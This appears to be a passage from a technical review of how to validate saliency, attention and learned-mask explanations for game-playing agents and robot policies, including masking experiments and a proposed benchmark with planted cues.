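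In the third case, the correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, measured over 1,000 frames, were weak and differed in direction among the five enemies. The saliency maps had seemed to show that nearer enemies were more salient, as one would expect of an agent that has learned to avoid them. These measurements were enough to show, before any intervention, that the pattern was barely there. When Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

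Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are tools for exploring what an agent might be doing, and that explaining its behaviour requires further experiments. Their experiments covered gradient, perturbation and object maps but no learned explainers. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test of learned masks by removing lane lines in Duckietown.

The method extends easily to a mask network, but a changed game may be unfamiliar to the explainer as well as to the policy. If the mask fails to follow a moved object, the researcher has to query the policy on the same frames to find out whether the explainer or the policy has changed its response.

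### Rerunning a robot's task

*VLA-Trace* compares attention maps with the effects of masking objects and parts of the robot in the robot's camera images. Attention weights determine how much a transformer, the type of network in these robot policies, draws on each part of its input. The researchers averaged the attention from the robot's action outputs to each image patch. They used object and robot labels to choose which regions to mask, not the bright areas of the maps, so the experiment tests which kinds of region matter rather than the exact map for each frame.

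On a set of ten long tasks, the most strongly attended patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time for the policy OpenVLA and 63% of the time for π0.5. Despite this gap, π0.5 seemed to depend on these regions no less than OpenVLA did. Painting over the target objects in the background colour cut success on the same tasks from 54% to 5% for OpenVLA and from 75% to 0% for π0.5. Painting over the whole robot was about as harmful to both.

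The effect also depends on the paint. This table gives the drop in success, in percentage points, averaged over four sets of tasks. Without masking, π0.5 succeeded 86.6% of the time and OpenVLA 69.5%.

| Masked region | π0.5, background colour | π0.5, black | π0.5, mosaic | OpenVLA, background colour | OpenVLA, black | OpenVLA, mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76.5 | 45.9 | 29.2 | 47.8 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
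| Gripper | 52.9 | 6.7 | 12.5 | 52.3 | 8.7 | 34.5 |
| Whole robot | 56.3 | 14.5 | 18.6 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 66.9 |

Painting the gripper black lowers π0.5's performance by about 7 points, while erasing the gripper with the background colour lowers performance by 53. Black paint removes the gripper's colour and texture but leaves its silhouette, so the image still shows where the gripper is. The background colour removes the silhouette too. π0.5 apparently depends much more on the gripper's position than on its appearance. Testing only one kind of mask would not have shown this.

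The best-supported result in the table is that OpenVLA depends on seeing the whole robot, because all three masks almost eliminate its success. When only one kind of mask does serious harm, the policy may be reacting to how strange the masked image looks. Either family of explainer could be tested the same way, by masking the highest-scoring patches in each frame and, in separate runs, an equal number of other patches.

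### Dependencies known in advance

The strongest check is to make an attribution map for an agent when researchers already know which inputs it depends on. Greydanus and colleagues came close to this by planting pixels in Atari frames that hinted at an expert's moves. They trained agents to copy those moves by supervised learning and stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents played at or above human level. In all three games, the maps for agents given real hints differed clearly from those for control agents given random hints.

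The maps also helped people find the hint. After seeing the maps, 68% of the 31 students in the Breakout survey said the first agent mainly used the hint pixels, and the share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%.

This is good evidence that blurring can detect a strong, isolated cue, but it leaves several gaps. Greydanus and colleagues describe the difference between the maps but don't score it. They planted the hint, but the agents learned how much to rely on it, so when the hinted agents' maps also marked the ball in some frames, that could be a mistake in the map or a real dependence. Changing the hint during play and recording how often the agents' moves changed would have measured their dependence on the hint directly.

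Planting features is harder in reinforcement learning than in image classification because, as Huber and colleagues note, there is no fixed dataset to edit and it's unclear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature. Training agents to copy an expert avoids this difficulty, but those agents may differ from ones that learn from rewards.

Researchers have tested learned explainers against known answers in simpler settings. Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X on artificial classification data with known relevant features, and Beechey and Şimşek compared FastSVERL with exact Shapley values in a small game. The comparison with Shapley values shows how accurately a network estimates them, but not whether they reflect causal dependence.

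*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) provides a different source of known answers. It recreates the Atari 2600 console in software, in two versions written in different programming languages. On 64 games, both versions exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a standard emulator, so every step from the joystick to the picture is known. A 2017 study partly inspired the work. In that study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated processor of the same family and found structure that looked meaningful, but they didn't recover how the chip was organised.

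The new versions are also differentiable, so gradient methods can run on them. An ordinary program looks up the number at address a in its memory r, and such a lookup has no useful gradient. Maier and colleagues write it as a sum over all the addresses,

$$r_a = \sum_i \mathbb{1}(i = a)\, r_i$$

which gives the same number and also has a gradient with respect to each memory cell. For decisions such as jumping to another part of the program, they use the exact result when running forwards and the gradient of a smooth approximation when working backwards.

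A demonstration with Space Invaders shows why a known mechanism is useful for checking an attribution. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon, but the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and the plain gradient through that number is exactly zero. A map based on this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect on the screen. After Maier and colleagues smoothed the position over neighbouring pixels, all the gradient fell on the cannon, with the correct sign for left and right and zero for up and down.

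This ground truth describes the console but not an agent that plays on it. A policy turns pixels into joystick moves, the reverse of what the console does, and the console's wiring does not show which pixels a trained network uses. Maier and colleagues state that they neither rank attribution methods nor study a learned agent. Their console could still help test agents, because a researcher can trace a pixel back to the memory that produced it, change that memory, and let the original game draw the next frame.

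### A test for both families

A direct comparison would combine the planted cue of Greydanus and colleagues with the altered games of Atrey and colleagues. Researchers would train several agents on the same game, each with a different relationship between a small cue on the screen and the right move:

| Agent | What the cue shows during training | Difficulty for the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted | The right move | Finding a few isolated pixels |
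| Control | A random move | Leaving a visible but useless cue unmarked |
| Redundant | The height of the ball | Finding two features that can replace each other |
| Conditional | The right move, but only when a lamp is on, in 1 state out of 1,000 | Recognising a rare dependence |

Training can't guarantee that an agent uses the cue as intended, so the researchers would measure its use. For object i in state s, let V_i be the other values that the game allows for that object, such as different positions. The average effect of changing it is

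$$e_i(s) = \frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{v \in V_i} D\bigl(\pi(s),\, \pi(s_{i \leftarrow v})\bigr)$$

where s_{i←v} is the state with object i changed to v and drawn by the game, and D is the distance between two sets of action probabilities. For the redundant agent, the researchers would also change the cue and the ball together, because changing either alone might have little effect.

A map's score would be the rank correlation between these effects and the map's total over each object. Suppose the measured effects in one state are 0.8 for the cue, 0.3 for the paddle, 0.05 for the ball and 0 for the opponent. A map that ranks the objects in that order scores 1. A tidy map that gives 0.9 to the ball, 0.8 to the paddle, 0.7 to the opponent and 0.1 to the cue scores −0.4, although most viewers would probably prefer it.

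Scoring must use changes that neither family of methods used to make its maps. Moving an object within the game qualifies, but filling with VisionMask's background or blurring a patch does not. The researchers would use some of the qualifying changes to choose each method's settings and keep the rest for the final score.

The comparison would apply learned explainers and perturbation methods to the same frozen policies and report how many queries each uses, including those used in training. The conditional agent would be the hardest case for a learned explainer, because only about 50 of 50,000 recorded states would have the lamp on. Perturbation methods treat a rare state like any other, but those that alter one patch at a time would fail on the redundant agent.

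When a learned explainer misses the cue, researchers could find out why by taking a sample of states and searching directly for the mask that minimises the explainer's training loss, without using the explainer network. If the search finds the cue, the network predicted poorly, and training on more states like these might help. If the search also misses the cue, more training won't help, because the loss doesn't reward marking it.
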